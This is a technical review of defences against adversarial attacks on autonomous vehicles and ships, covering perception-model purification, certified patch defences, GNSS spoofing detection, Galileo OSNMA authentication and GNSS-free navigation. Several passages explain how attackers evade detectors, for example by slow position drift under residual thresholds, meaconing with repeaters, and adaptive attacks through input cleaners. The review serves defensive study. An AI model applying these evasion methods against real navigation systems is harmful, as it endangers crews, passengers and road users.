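Diffusion models are also slow. In *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025) argue that such cleaners need far more computing than the networks they protect, which makes them impractical on a car's computer. They instead propose a small network that repeatedly smooths a LiDAR range image while keeping it close to the measured distances. It has about 1 per cent as many parameters as the segmentation network that labels the scan.

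Researchers attacked a segmentation network with projected gradient descent on recordings from a university campus. The strongest attack lowered the network's score, which measures how well the predicted areas match the true ones, from 52.7 to 34.4 out of 100. Adversarial retraining raised it to 43.2, the researchers' own small input cleaner to 45.1, and a much larger GAN-based cleaner to 43.8. Even the best defence recovered only 58 per cent of the loss. The researchers also ran their cleaner on a demonstration vehicle. The attack used only the segmentation network's gradients, so these scores don't measure how the cleaner would perform against an attacker who targeted both the network and the cleaner.

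### When the attacker knows the defence

An adaptive attacker treats the cleaner and the perception model as one system and looks for a change to the input that still fools the model after cleaning. This is straightforward if the cleaner is a small network, because the attacker can compute gradients through it. A diffusion cleaner is harder to attack because it runs its network many times per image and adds new randomness each time. Computing the full gradient takes a lot of memory, and the result can be unreliable. Early evaluations therefore used weaker attacks, which made the defence look stronger than it was.

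Kang, Song and Li addressed this in 2023 with DiffAttack, a different method from the attack of the same name in Zeng and colleagues' comparison. It splits the gradient calculation into segments to save memory, and disrupts the cleaning at intermediate steps as well as at the end. This stronger test of the same defences reduced the measured accuracy of classifiers protected by diffusion cleaning by over 20 per cent on small photographs and over 10 per cent on larger ones, compared with the best previous attacks.

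One response has been to retrain the cleaner using a form of adversarial training. ADBM, published in 2025 by a team that includes several of PBCAT's developers, trains a diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into the clean originals. DiffPure, by contrast, uses a model trained only on ordinary images. ADBM was tested on image classifiers, not on driving systems.

In Li and colleagues' adaptive tests on detectors, defences without adversarial training performed poorly. None of the ten tested scored above 6 against either type of adversarial clothing, and two scored lower against the patch (24.1 and 19.3) than a detector with no defence (37.3).

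Wu and colleagues defend the detector by continually changing it. For each camera frame, their system, AdROD, uses small networks and random numbers to generate up to ten slightly different versions of the detector, each with its own scrambling of the image. An attacker can know the whole design but not the random numbers. In its continuous mode, AdROD reduced the success rate of a stop-sign attack from 72.8 to 19.5 per cent. The best adaptive attack the researchers tried raised this only to 25.7 per cent.

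That adaptive test may have been too easy. Designing a patch against ten generated detectors at once cut its success rate against the ordinary, undefended detector to between 22 and 33 per cent. The search evidently failed to find a strong patch, and a better search might find one.

The physical evidence for AdROD is stronger than for most defences. On a private road, attacks using a printed patch on a stop sign succeeded an average of 2.5 per cent of the time in continuous mode. In recordings from a separate vehicle security challenge, where the car drove at 20 kilometres an hour and the sign appeared smaller, two patches still succeeded 22 and 31 per cent of the time, down from 72 and 76 per cent.

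Running ten detectors reduced the frame rate on an embedded computer from 66.9 to 5.4 frames a second. A second mode, which starts the extra detectors only when a tracked object suddenly disappears, averaged 13.9 frames a second during an attack. In simulation, neither mode missed a stop sign at speeds up to 35 kilometres an hour, but the second mode occasionally missed one at 40. The second mode can't help if the patch hides the sign from the start, because the sign is never tracked. Neither mode addresses attacks that create false objects.

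### Guarantees against patches

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the answer, so new attacks within that limit can't defeat it. PatchCleanser does this for image classifiers by covering parts of the image with masks that are large enough, and close enough together, that at least one completely hides the patch wherever it is. The classifier's answer for that masked image can't depend on the patch. If the answers differ between masks, the software adds a second mask to find an answer that stays the same.

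The guarantee holds only for images that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks when there is no patch. For those images, it covers any patch pattern, including one designed by an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. Checking this with 36 mask positions involves 630 different pairs, and ordinary use needs at least 36 runs of the classifier per image.

PatchCleanser's guarantee covers patches of up to 2 per cent of the image area, according to Lopez Pellicer and colleagues. In a 640 by 640 pixel image, that is a square about 90 pixels wide. A patch of this size leaves plenty of an object visible if the object fills most of the picture, but a distant stop sign in a street scene may be smaller than 90 pixels, so a mask that hides the patch could hide the whole sign.

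ObjectSeeker applies masking to object detectors. Wu and colleagues measured its processing time at 96.6 times that of the undefended detector. On the embedded computer where that detector ran at 66.9 frames a second, the same ratio would mean about 1.4 seconds per frame, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 20 metres. ObjectSeeker barely affected accuracy on ordinary images, but it reduced the success of the main stop-sign attack only from 72.8 to 65.1 per cent and had no effect on one of the car attacks. Wu and colleagues attribute these failures to patches that overlap the object. The failures don't contradict the proof, which covers only objects that the detector can still find with the patch area masked.

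Lopez Pellicer and colleagues nevertheless rank certified defences among the most promising ways to counter physical attacks, while *LipSSD* describes certified defences for object detection as still at an early stage. A guarantee about the detections in one frame would also not ensure that the car stops in time.

### False positions

Retraining a perception model or cleaning its inputs does not correct a false satellite position. The GNSS receiver computes that position from signal arrival times without using the perception model, so a detector could identify every object correctly while the vehicle steered by the wrong coordinates. These defences also do not correct a forged AIS report sent to a ship, because the error is in the reported data and not in how a network interprets an image. A more reliable camera model can still help indirectly. The LD³ defence detected false positions by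 comparing them with lane markings, and that comparison is reliable only if the model finds the markings correctly.

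## Anomaly detection for positions, tracks and sensor data

An anomaly detector checks for false data by comparing new readings with a prediction based on the vehicle's own motion, the laws of physics or past traffic. This approach works for satellite navigation positions, ship tracks and LiDAR scans.

### The residual test

A residual of 8 metres may be ordinary for one receiver and alarming for another, so many detectors divide it by σ, its normal spread:

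scaled residual = (received − predicted) ÷ σ

σ = √(prediction error² + receiver error²)

In the earlier Kalman filter example, the residual was 8 metres. If the prediction and the receiver each have a typical error of 4 metres, σ is 5.7 metres and the scaled residual is 1.4. With an alarm threshold of 3, the software accepts the reading. A jump of 2 kilometres gives a scaled residual of about 350 and triggers the alarm.

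Lowering the threshold catches smaller attacks but causes more false alarms. If the errors are normally distributed, a threshold of 3 standard deviations in either direction flags 0.27 per cent of genuine readings, and a threshold of 2 flags 4.6 per cent.

### A drift of one knot

A 5-kilometre threshold, like the one in the Georgia Tech study of ship tracks, is suited to detecting sudden jumps. A false drift of 1 knot adds only about 31 metres between reports sent a minute apart, but after three hours the false position is 5.6 kilometres from the true one. If the autopilot has been steering to cancel the apparent drift, the ship itself is that far off its route.

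The residual stays small because the filter's estimate follows the false track. Suppose the filter predicts the ship's true motion correctly and has a gain of one half. Each minute, the false position moves another 31 metres from the truth, and the filter then closes half of the gap. The other half carries over:

next residual = (1 − gain) × last residual + 31

| Time since the drift began | Residual (m) | False displacement (m) |
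|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 31 | 31 |
| 2 minutes | 46 | 62 |
| 5 minutes | 60 | 154 |
| 1 hour | 62 | 1,852 |
| 3 hours | 62 | 5,556 |

The residual levels off at 31 ÷ gain, or 62 metres, while the displacement keeps growing. Many filters also estimate speed from successive GNSS positions. These filters soon include the extra knot in their speed estimate, so the residual shrinks towards zero.

A threshold of 50 metres would catch the drift in the table within three minutes, but a real current of 1 knot could also trigger it. Bhatti and Humphreys faced the same difficulty with their detector.

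### Adding up small discrepancies

Cars have an advantage here because wheel sensors measure motion over the road directly, with no current to confuse them. A detector can compare the distance and direction between two GNSS positions with the movement that the car's own sensors measured. It can also add up discrepancies that are too small to trigger an alarm individually. One such running total is

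aₜ = max(0, ρ × aₜ₋₁ + qₜ)

Here q is the squared scaled residual minus its normal level and a tolerance, and ρ (at most 1) sets how much of the previous total the software keeps.

Suppose the normal level and the tolerance add up to 2, and a slow drift holds the squared scaled residual at 3. A single-reading test with a threshold of 3 never raises an alarm, because the squared residual would have to reach 9. With ρ = 1, the running total grows by 1 with each reading and reaches 15 after 15 readings. With ρ = 0.9, it levels off at 10. Discounting the earlier total keeps old noise from building up, but it also lets a weak enough drift continue undetected indefinitely.

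### Liquid networks on recorded drives

Two recent detectors feed evidence of this kind into a liquid network. This is a neural network with a memory that it updates at every reading:

new memory = (1 − λ) × old memory + λ × new evidence

In a liquid network, λ changes with the evidence, so the memory can respond quickly to some patterns and slowly to others. Sabir, Pang and Ashraf presented the first detector in August 2026, in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Its inputs include the size of the discrepancy, how fast it is changing, and whether that change is speeding up. Their September version, in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, adds the running total and raises an alarm only after eight suspicious readings in a row.

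Both studies used AV-GPS, a public collection of measurements from real drives with and without GPS spoofing. The researchers trained each detector on part of the largest set in the collection, then tested it on the rest of that set, on drives at a different location with some tree cover, and on one continuous drive that included two attacks.

| Test data | Detector | False alarms (% of genuine readings) | Missed (% of spoofed readings) | Attacks detected | Delay |
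|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest set | August | 0.9 | 4.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Largest set | September | 0.3 | 15.2 | all | 3.5 s on average |
| Different location | August | 12.6 | 0.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Different location | September | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3 of 4 | 19 s on average |
| Continuous drive | August | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2 of 2 | 4 and 3 readings |
| Continuous drive | September | 12.7 | 17.0 | 2 of 2 | 16 s and 54 s |

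Neither detector kept its false alarms low everywhere. The August version did badly at the new location, where three of the four ordinary types of network it was compared with had fewer false alarms. The September version largely fixed that problem but did badly on the continuous drive. An ordinary Kalman filter detector also caught both attacks on that drive, with no false alarms and a shorter average delay (25.5 seconds, compared with 35). One drive with two attacks is too little evidence to establish which method is better, but there is no reason here to prefer the network.

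The evidence for adding up discrepancies is stronger. When Sabir and colleagues removed the running total from the September detector, the share of spoofed readings it caught in the largest set fell from 85 to 12 per cent, and the average delay rose from 3.5 to 166 seconds. When they instead removed the information about how the discrepancy was changing, the detector caught 98 per cent of spoofed readings but raised false alarms on 33 per cent of genuine ones.

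Both detectors assume that the attacker can't falsify the car's motion sensors.

### Detectors trained on simulated signals

A detector can also work on the pseudoranges inside the receiver, before they are used to compute a position. Zelinka and colleagues trained networks on more than 67,000 simulated sequences of aircraft approaching a runway. The training data paired each attacked flight with an identical flight without the attack, a comparison that real recordings can't provide.

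The best model raised a false alarm on about 0.06 per cent of genuine readings and missed about 0.5 per cent of spoofed ones. Its error rate was 0.31 per cent for gradual, targeted attacks and 0.03 per cent for regional attacks with sudden jumps. One likely reason is that the networks received only the change in each pseudorange's rate of change. A steady drift adds nearly the same amount to a pseudorange every second, so it barely affects this quantity except when the drift starts, stops or speeds up.

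Errors in the simulated attacker's estimates of the true signals also helped the networks, so the results depend on how realistic those errors were. Zelinka and colleagues say that real-world use needs further study.

Learned detectors tend to do well on the attacks in their training data but "collapse when the attack changes", according to TranSpread's *Teaching AI the laws of navigation* (2026), a press release for a detector that uses physical relationships between signals. Its example is a receiver that was stationary in training and then starts to move. The liquid networks had a milder version of this problem, mostly extra false alarms.

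### Comparing manoeuvres with a vision-language model

A detector can compare manoeuvres instead of distances. If the GNSS track shows a left turn while the camera shows a right turn, at least one of them is wrong. In *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026), Aldeen, Irfan and colleagues trained two vision-language models to classify a car as going straight, stopped, turning left or turning right. Each model receives camera frames from four seconds of driving and a sentence describing the changes in speed, acceleration and turning rate.

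The researchers trained the models on drives in Tokyo and tested them on drives in Tuscaloosa, Alabama, where the camera was different and traffic was on the other side of the road. They simulated all the attacks by editing the recorded GNSS coordinates, without transmitting false signals.

| Simulated attack | What the false track shows | Detected by LLaVA | Detected by NVILA |
|---|---|---|---|
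| Wrong turn | A turn in the opposite direction, fitted to a real road | 10 of 10 turns | 10 of 10 turns |
| Stop | Slow movement while the car is stationary | 20 of 20 clips | 20 of 20 clips |
| Overshoot | A fixed position while the car is moving | 56 of 60 clips | 53 of 60 clips |

The clips overlapped in time, so they may represent far fewer than 80 separate stop and overshoot attacks.

Detecting these attacks probably does not require such a large model. If a moving car's GNSS position is frozen, a simple comparison with the wheel speed reveals the conflict. The system makes that comparison first and uses the vision-language model only for confirmation. While choosing which sensors to include, the researchers also trained a much smaller network on speed, acceleration and rotation alone. It scored 96 per cent at identifying manoeuvres, compared with 95 per cent for the vision-language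 models, although the two scores may not come from the same drives. Without the camera, the larger models' accuracy fell to between 82 and 86 per cent.

Each run of the model took about half a second on a data-centre graphics processor and used up to 16 gigabytes of memory. The software ran the model on only 14 per cent of clips, mainly those in which the car's motion was changing, which reduced the average time to about 70 milliseconds per clip. Aldeen and colleagues present these figures as a proof of concept, not as evidence that the system would run on a car's computer.

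The study gives no false-alarm rate for normal driving. It also excludes slow drift, because a car 3 metres from its reported position is still driving straight, as its GNSS track shows. The researchers claim in their conclusion that the system would withstand an attacker who also compromised the camera, but they assumed throughout that the camera had not been compromised and never tested the claim. Burbano and colleagues' success with printed signs is a reason to doubt it.

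### Reconstructing ship tracks

Someone monitoring ships from shore has no access to their motion sensors and must judge each AIS track on its own or against other traffic. Sharma, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Physics-informed Diffusion for Anomaly Detection in Trajectories*, used a diffusion model for this. The model learns to remove noise from ordinary tracks. To test a new track, the software adds noise to it, has the model reconstruct it, and measures

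reconstruction error = sum of (original position − reconstructed position)²

The model reconstructs familiar movements well and unusual ones badly, so the software flags any track whose reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. During training, the researchers also penalised physically inconsistent reconstructions. For example, a ship heading due north at 5 metres a second should move 50 metres north in ten seconds. The model also takes nearby ships' tracks into account.

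The researchers used more than 1.1 million ship tracks from a US collection and 132,135 from Denmark. Because they had few confirmed examples of deception, they created anomalies by altering the times between reports to change the apparent speed by up to 50 per cent, and by adding sharp turns and gradual drift. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of anomalies it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.97 on the US data and 0.98 on the Danish data. The best earlier method scored 0.90 and 0.91. Without the physical rules, the new detector scored 0.93 and 0.94, so the rules account for slightly more than half of the improvement.

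These scores are hard to convert into a false-alarm rate. In the main test, 5 per cent of the tracks were anomalous. On the US data, the detector reportedly caught 98 per cent of the anomalies, and 96 per cent of its alarms were correct. For 1,000 tracks, that would mean one missed anomaly and two false alarms, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent, but the study reports 97 per cent. The researchers may have averaged the scores in a way they don't explain.

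The physical rules also suit cars better than ships. They come from a simplified model of a wheeled vehicle that never slides sideways, but wind and currents constantly push ships sideways. Sharma and colleagues argue that the rules can expose a replayed recording of an old voyage if it runs at an abnormal speed. A replay at the original speed would break none of the rules. A track from a generative model could be even harder to flag.

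### Checks on LiDAR points

LiDAR scans can be checked physically in a way that position reports cannot, because a solid object blocks the sensor's view of whatever is behind it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, found that three common types of detector did not make this check. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points, but the detectors classified as few as 60 false points as a car. Their training scans included partly hidden cars that returned few points. So few points are plausible for a car partly hidden by a lorry, but not for one in plain view a few metres ahead.

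The researchers' defence, CARLO, checks whether a detected car is solid. It looks for empty space inside the box the detector drew around the object, and for LiDAR points behind the box. Suppose the LiDAR fires 1,000 pulses towards the box. If 60 return from inside it and 900 from the road beyond, most of the pulses have passed through the supposed car, so it isn't solid.

In tests on recorded scans, CARLO reduced the attack's average success rate from about 80 per cent to 5.5 per cent. A redesigned detector that makes better use of the view from the sensor reduced it to 2.3 per cent. Sun and colleagues also found that both defences resisted adaptive attacks, but assumed that an attacker could place at most 200 points. Sato and colleagues later placed more than 6,000, enough to fill in the outline of a car and replace many of the echoes from behind it. CARLO would probably be less effective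 against that attack, and it isn't designed to detect a real object that an attacker has erased.

Software can also check whether objects move consistently from one scan to the next. A car travelling at 15 metres a second, with ten scans a second, moves 1.5 metres between scans, so a parked van 20 metres ahead should be 18.5 metres away in the next scan. A false object with a fixed delay stays 20 metres away, which is normal for a vehicle driving ahead at the same speed but impossible for a stationary object such as a wall.

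The same reasoning applies to objects that vanish. A pedestrian who was clearly visible at 40 metres shouldn't disappear at 38.5 metres unless something has come between them and the car. If they disappear without such an obstruction, the software could keep them on its list of objects and slow the car. This check doesn't work if the attack hides the pedestrian before the LiDAR first detects them.

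Smooth false motion is harder to detect. Nagata and colleagues' moving wall stayed just within the distance the software allowed between scans. Old but genuine scans, as in the DejaVu attack, also pass many such checks.

### False alarms in a day of driving

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a detector unusable in practice. A detector that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks in a day of continuous use. If it wrongly raises an alarm on 1 per cent of genuine readings, the vehicle gets 864 false alarms a day, or one every 100 seconds. There would be about 233 a day at 0.27 per cent, the September detector's rate in its best test, and nearly 11,000 at 12.7 per cent, its rate on the continuous drive.

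Because attacks are rare, most alarms would also be false. If the vehicle came under attack for ten minutes once every 100 days, a detector that caught every second of the attack would produce 600 correct alarms and about 86,400 false ones over those 100 days. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. A crew would soon ignore such a detector, and a car that braked at every alarm would be dangerous.

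Waiting for several suspicious readings in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million per check, or about once every 12 days. But false alarms tend to cluster, because the trees or the faulty sensor that caused one are usually still there a second later. If half of all false alarms were followed by another, three in a row would occur about 216 times a day.

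When Sabir and colleagues required the September detector to find eight suspicious readings instead of three, false alarms fell only from 0.75 to 0.27 per cent, and the delay rose from 1 to 3.5 seconds. A much stricter probability threshold eliminated false alarms in the same test but increased the delay to 15.5 seconds, during which a car on a highway can travel more than 400 metres.

### Staying under the threshold

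An attacker who knows the detector can choose false positions that it will accept. A slow drift is enough to evade a simple residual test. For a learned detector, an attacker can search for false positions that it classifies as normal, much as attackers search for adversarial images. In CARLA simulations, researchers trained a support vector machine, a common type of classifier, to detect GPS spoofing, then evaded it using modest shifts in position and noise that resembled normal data.

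*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025) tested a similar restriction on drones with a learned navigation system. The attack used only false positions that the autopilot's spoofing check would accept, and it still worked in experiments. *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing* (2025) proposes a defence for such drones that monitors the learned controller. The controller constantly estimates how good each possible action would be, and the detector looks for a sudden change in the pattern of those estimates.

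Staying under a threshold still costs the attacker time:

time needed = displacement ÷ fastest undetected drift

The attack would take about 11 minutes to move the yacht White Rose of Drachs 700 metres off course, but the detector usually caught the faster second stage. An attacker who kept to the first stage's rate of 0.5 metres a second would need 23 minutes. Because the detector runs a test every 250 seconds, it would then have five chances to raise an alarm instead of two. The crew would also have longer to notice a landmark in the wrong place.

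Such a limit protects a car much less, because a car on a local street touches the lane line after drifting only 0.29 metres. Even at 2 centimetres a second, it drifts that far in less than 15 seconds. But a strict limit would hinder attacks such as FusionRipper, which rapidly increases the false offset once the filter becomes vulnerable.

The attacker cannot use the whole permitted range, because ordinary noise adds to the false offset. If noise alone often produces a scaled residual of 2, an attacker facing a threshold of 3 can safely add only about 1. Any error the attacker makes in tracking the victim also adds to the residual.

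Regional spoofing often makes ships' positions jump by many kilometres, so even a basic residual test should catch much of the current interference in the Gulf and the Black Sea. However, the alarm does not give the crew a replacement position, which they still need to navigate.

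## Signal authentication and navigation without satellites

After an alarm, a ship or car may be able to recover its position by separating the genuine satellite signals from the false ones. If jamming has drowned out the genuine signals, the vehicle needs a source of position that doesn't use navigation satellites.

### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. Since 24 July 2025 it has run a free service called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication), the first of its kind for any such system, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026). OSNMA authenticates the navigation message, in which each satellite broadcasts its orbit, its clock corrections and the time.

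An ordinary digital signature could do this. Galileo's operators would sign each message with a private key, and receivers would check it with a public key that can't create signatures. But OSNMA has room for only 20 bits a second, so a typical 512-bit signature would take about 26 seconds to send. OSNMA mostly uses 40-bit tags instead:

tag = F(key, navigation data)

The same key creates the tag and checks it. If every receiver stored that key in advance, an attacker could extract it from one receiver and forge messages for all the others. Galileo therefore broadcasts the data and the tag first and releases the key about 30 seconds later. The receiver stores the message, recomputes the tag when the key arrives, and checks that it matches the tag it received. An attacker who picks up the key can then make valid tags, but receivers no longer accept new messages that use that key. A random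 guess at a tag would be right about once in a trillion attempts.

The receiver must also check that the key came from Galileo. The operators prepare a long chain of keys in advance, using a function H that nobody can practically reverse:

earlier key = H(later key)

The sender computes the chain from the last key to the first, then releases the keys in the opposite order. When a new key arrives, the receiver applies H to it and checks that the result matches the previous key it accepted. Old keys don't reveal future ones, because deriving them would require reversing H. An ordinary signature authenticates the start of the chain, so one long signature supports many short tags.

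The delay protects only receivers with a roughly correct clock. If a receiver's clock were ten minutes slow, an attacker could wait for the keys, forge messages with valid tags, and send them as if they were current. OSNMA therefore needs a trusted time source accurate to within five minutes at start-up, according to *Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* by IALA, the international organisation for marine aids to navigation. For receivers whose clocks are only that accurate, Galileo sends some tags whose keys follow more than five minutes later.

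### Genuine messages that arrive late

An attacker can also deceive a receiver by rebroadcasting genuine signals with their data unchanged, which is called meaconing. INTERTANKO's *Jamming and Spoofing of Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS)* (2025), a guide from the tanker owners' association, lists it separately from ordinary spoofing. Meaconing works because a pseudorange depends on the signal's arrival time, and OSNMA authenticates only the signal's data.

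A repeater could pick up every satellite signal at one antenna and retransmit them all to a ship 5 kilometres away. As in regional spoofing, the shared delay changes only the clock error, so the ship's receiver computes the position of the repeater's antenna, and all the authentication tags are valid. The extra delay is about 17 microseconds, far too short to be caught by a check that tolerates errors of seconds or minutes. Placing the ship somewhere else is harder because the attacker would have to separate the signals and delay each by a different amount, but the tags would still be valid.

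ESA took OSNMA receivers to Jammertest, the outdoor trials in Norway, where the receivers distinguished Galileo's genuine message from a maliciously modified one. OSNMA was designed to stop this attack, but ESA reports no results for rebroadcast signals. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service doesn't prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, but helps receivers identify data that lacks authentication.

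A second service will protect the ranging signal itself. Galileo's operators began testing it in December 2025 and aimed to encrypt one signal component across all the satellites during 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025). An attacker won't be able to generate the encrypted code in advance but could still use a repeater to pass it on unchanged, so receivers will need other checks.

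### How many vehicles can use it

More than 20 receiver models support OSNMA, according to *OSNMA success stories and new support tools* (Catalano, 2026), a presentation from the EU agency that runs the service. ESA says many other receivers need only a software update to support it. An older receiver without the update will still accept unauthenticated messages.

On the road, lorries and buses are the main users of OSNMA. Since December 2025, all those newly registered in the EU must have a tachograph (the device that records driving hours) that supports OSNMA. Catalano puts this market at around 2 million units. Tachographs don't steer vehicles, so this figure is a poor guide to how many vehicles navigate by authenticated positions. The presentation gives no figure for passenger cars.

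It has none for ships either. Their use of OSNMA for navigation depends on a ruling by the IMO, and Catalano expects uptake to accelerate if the IMO supports it. An EU-funded project has developed a ship receiver that is close to market, and Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positioning on new patrol vessels. These are early adopters, and for now most merchant ships have no obligation to follow them.

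OSNMA covers only Galileo, while most receivers combine several systems. Unauthenticated GPS signals can therefore influence a receiver's position unless it ignores GPS, which means losing many of its satellites. Galileo's operators plan to broadcast authentication for GPS data too.

### Antennas that measure direction

Real satellites are spread across the sky, whereas a spoofer usually sends all its false signals from one place. Two antennas side by side can reveal the difference, because a signal from one side reaches the nearer antenna slightly earlier:

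phase difference = spacing × sin(angle) ÷ wavelength

With two antennas half a wavelength apart, a satellite directly overhead produces a phase difference of 0 cycles. Satellites 30 degrees from vertical on either side, in line with the antennas, produce differences of 0.25 and −0.25 cycles. A transmitter on the horizon along the same line produces a difference of 0.5 cycles for every satellite it imitates. The receiver can flag these identical differences as suspicious without knowing the ship's heading.

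A cruder check compares the positions computed by two ordinary receivers. If their antennas are 50 metres apart on a ship, the positions should be about 50 metres apart too. When both receivers accept signals from a single spoofing antenna, they compute the same position, which is a sign of spoofing.

An array of several antennas can also combine its signals to cancel anything arriving from a chosen direction, which works against both jamming and spoofing. According to *GPS systems*, a notice from the marine contractors' association IMCA, such controlled reception pattern antennas have mitigated all but the strongest local jamming. However, an array of four antennas can cancel signals from at most three directions, and it loses any genuine satellite near one of them. Reflections from a ship's own structure also make the measurements less precise.

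Spoofing becomes much harder because a single transmitter or repeater is no longer enough. A convincing attack needs a separate source for each satellite, in roughly the right part of the sky. The sources must be synchronised to within nanoseconds and keep pace with the target, and at sea most of them would have to fly. A careful attacker could still jam the ship from several sides, which is far easier and leaves it with no satellite position.

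### Inertial sensors and their growing error

An inertial system starts from a known position and adds up the accelerations and rotations it measures, along with their errors. If an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, the position error after time t is

error = ½ × b × t²

If the accelerometer bias b is 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the position error is 5 centimetres after ten seconds, 1.8 metres after a minute and 180 metres after ten minutes. On a local street, where 0.29 metres of drift puts a car on the lane line, a car relying on that sensor alone would reach the line in about 24 seconds. A ship in open water can tolerate much more drift. Over hours, the error follows a more complicated pattern, and small errors in the rotation sensors matter more.

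Wheel sensors can slow the growth of inertial position error in a car, but a ship's speed log does not measure the effect of currents. Any error in the starting position also carries over into the inertial estimate. If a slow drift has been corrupting the GNSS position for an hour before the alarm, switching to inertial navigation preserves the false displacement.

Good inertial systems are still attractive for uncrewed vessels. In October 2026 the French company Exail announced that a leading navy had chosen its inertial systems for an entire fleet of uncrewed surface vessels, according to Shephard Media's *Fleet-wide USV agreement highlights growing demand for resilient navigation*. Merchant ships have fewer backups than aircraft, which have radio beacons and high-grade inertial systems, according to Shaw (2025) in *Staying alert to jamming and spoofing*.

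### Matching radar to a map: the Solent trial

A vessel near land can stop inertial error from growing by comparing its surroundings with a map. One common method is a particle filter, which keeps thousands of guesses about the vessel's position. After each movement, the software shifts every guess by the estimated motion, works out what the radar should show from there, and gives more weight to guesses that match the real radar image. Suppose three guesses put a boat 100, 150 and 300 metres along a channel, with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The estimate is

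0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 + 0.1 × 300 = 130 metres

The software then drops the poor guesses, makes new ones near the good ones, and repeats the process. The spread of the guesses shows how uncertain the estimate is.

In October 2026 the British company Voyant announced that it had demonstrated this method to the UK Ministry of Defence. Its software ran in real time aboard a Kraken K3 Scout, an autonomous surface vessel, in the Solent, the strait between the Isle of Wight and the English mainland. It compared live radar images with existing maps to find the vessel's position without GNSS. Naval News' *Voyant Successfully Demonstrates GNSS-denied Navigation for UK MoD* (2026) is a Voyant press release, and MarineLink's *Voyant Demos GPS-Denied Navigation on Autonomous Vessel for UK MOD* is a shorter account of the same trial. Neither reports the system's accuracy or the length of the run, or indicates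 that anyone jammed or spoofed GNSS during it. The trial is therefore evidence that the software can run on a real vessel, but not of how reliable it is.

The Solent also suits the method because it has coastline on both sides. The method doesn't work out of radar range of land, where there is nothing to match. A long straight shore gives a vessel's distance from land but not its position along the shore, and LiDAR has the same weakness beside a plain wall. Tides also move the waterline away from the mapped one. Navtech Radar, which sells a different radar positioning system, expects accuracy better than 10 centimetres, but only within 500 metres of infrastructure. Camera matching has similar limits and gets worse in darkness and fog, though it suits cars better than vessels because roads have many markings, signs and buildings.

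Map matching doesn't use satellite signals, so an attacker would have to falsify the radar or LiDAR data instead, as Nagata and colleagues did with LiDAR.

### Other radio signals

Away from the coast, a ship could navigate by eLoran, a modern version of a wartime radio system that uses powerful low-frequency transmitters on land. The United Kingdom is building an eLoran network. A UK paper to IMO, reproduced in IFSMA's *eLORAN Alternative to GNSS*, describes the signals as highly resistant to jamming and spoofing. According to the paper, full positioning should be available in the English Channel and the Strait of Dover by 2030 and in the North Sea from 2032. Ships would need new receivers, and IMO would have to agree on standards for them. The system would not help ships on mid-ocean routes beyond the transmitters' range.

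Kassas, whose laboratory develops navigation using ordinary mobile phone signals, reports near-lane-level accuracy for ground vehicles, including during live GPS jamming. The same laboratory has navigated a vessel off Greenland using signals from low-orbit communication satellites. This method would help in open water, but it still depends on satellites and isn't yet standard ship equipment. An older study backed by ESA concluded that no single system could replace satellite navigation and proposed combining several.

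### What authorities asked for in October 2026

In Guidance Note 719, issued on 1 October 2026, the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) warns that GNSS is "no longer universally available at certain locations" and encourages shipowners, ports and crews to review their contingency plans (quoted in Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS*, 2026). PortNews reports that the MCA told mariners to practise fixing their position by radar, visual bearings, the stars and dead reckoning, which estimates position from the last fix, heading, speed and time. The guidance is advisory and adds no new equipment rule. Yachting Monthly adds that many alternatives to GNSS are unlikely to be available at scale soon, which explains the emphasis on older skills.

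Radar is the most useful of these methods near land in poor visibility, but it isn't always independent of GNSS. In a Royal Institute of Navigation survey that the UK paper cites, 212 of 271 respondents had experienced GNSS interference, and 51 per cent reported effects on radar. The institute suspects the cause is radar software that takes GNSS data as an input. A crew can avoid the problem by measuring ranges and bearings to charted landmarks directly. Laying the radar picture over the electronic chart can also expose a false position, because the echoes no longer line up with the charted coast. *GNSS disruption at sea*, published by the shipping insurer UK P&I Club, calls this one of the most effective ways to detect anomalies if the crew sets it up correctly and watches it.

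Much of the MCA's advice assumes there are people on the bridge. On an uncrewed ship, an operator ashore could take bearings from the camera and radar feeds while the communication link held. If the link failed, the ship would need software to do the same work, which is what the Solent trial attempted.

ClassNK, a Japanese classification society (a body that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them), revised its *Guidelines for Advanced Safety Measures* on 20 October to cover ships with systems that detect GNSS jamming and spoofing and warn the crew, according to PortNews. This does not amount to requiring every ship to install such a system. After a warning, crews would still depend on the skills and backups that the MCA wants them to maintain.

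### False reports from other ships

Even a ship that knows its exact position can receive false AIS reports from ships misled by the same interference, so the UK P&I Club advises crews to treat AIS with caution. OSNMA also doesn't prevent a crew from falsifying its own AIS reports, because it authenticates the data that reaches the receiver, not the position the ship transmits.

Catalano reports that using OSNMA in VDES, a newer radio system for exchanging data between ships and shore, has been widely discussed. To stop self-spoofing, a ship would need a tamper-resistant unit that computed the position and signed the report, much as a tachograph is built to resist tampering by a driver who wants to hide working hours. Even then, a repeater could mislead the unit, and older ships would still send unsigned reports, which other ships would have to check by radar or camera.
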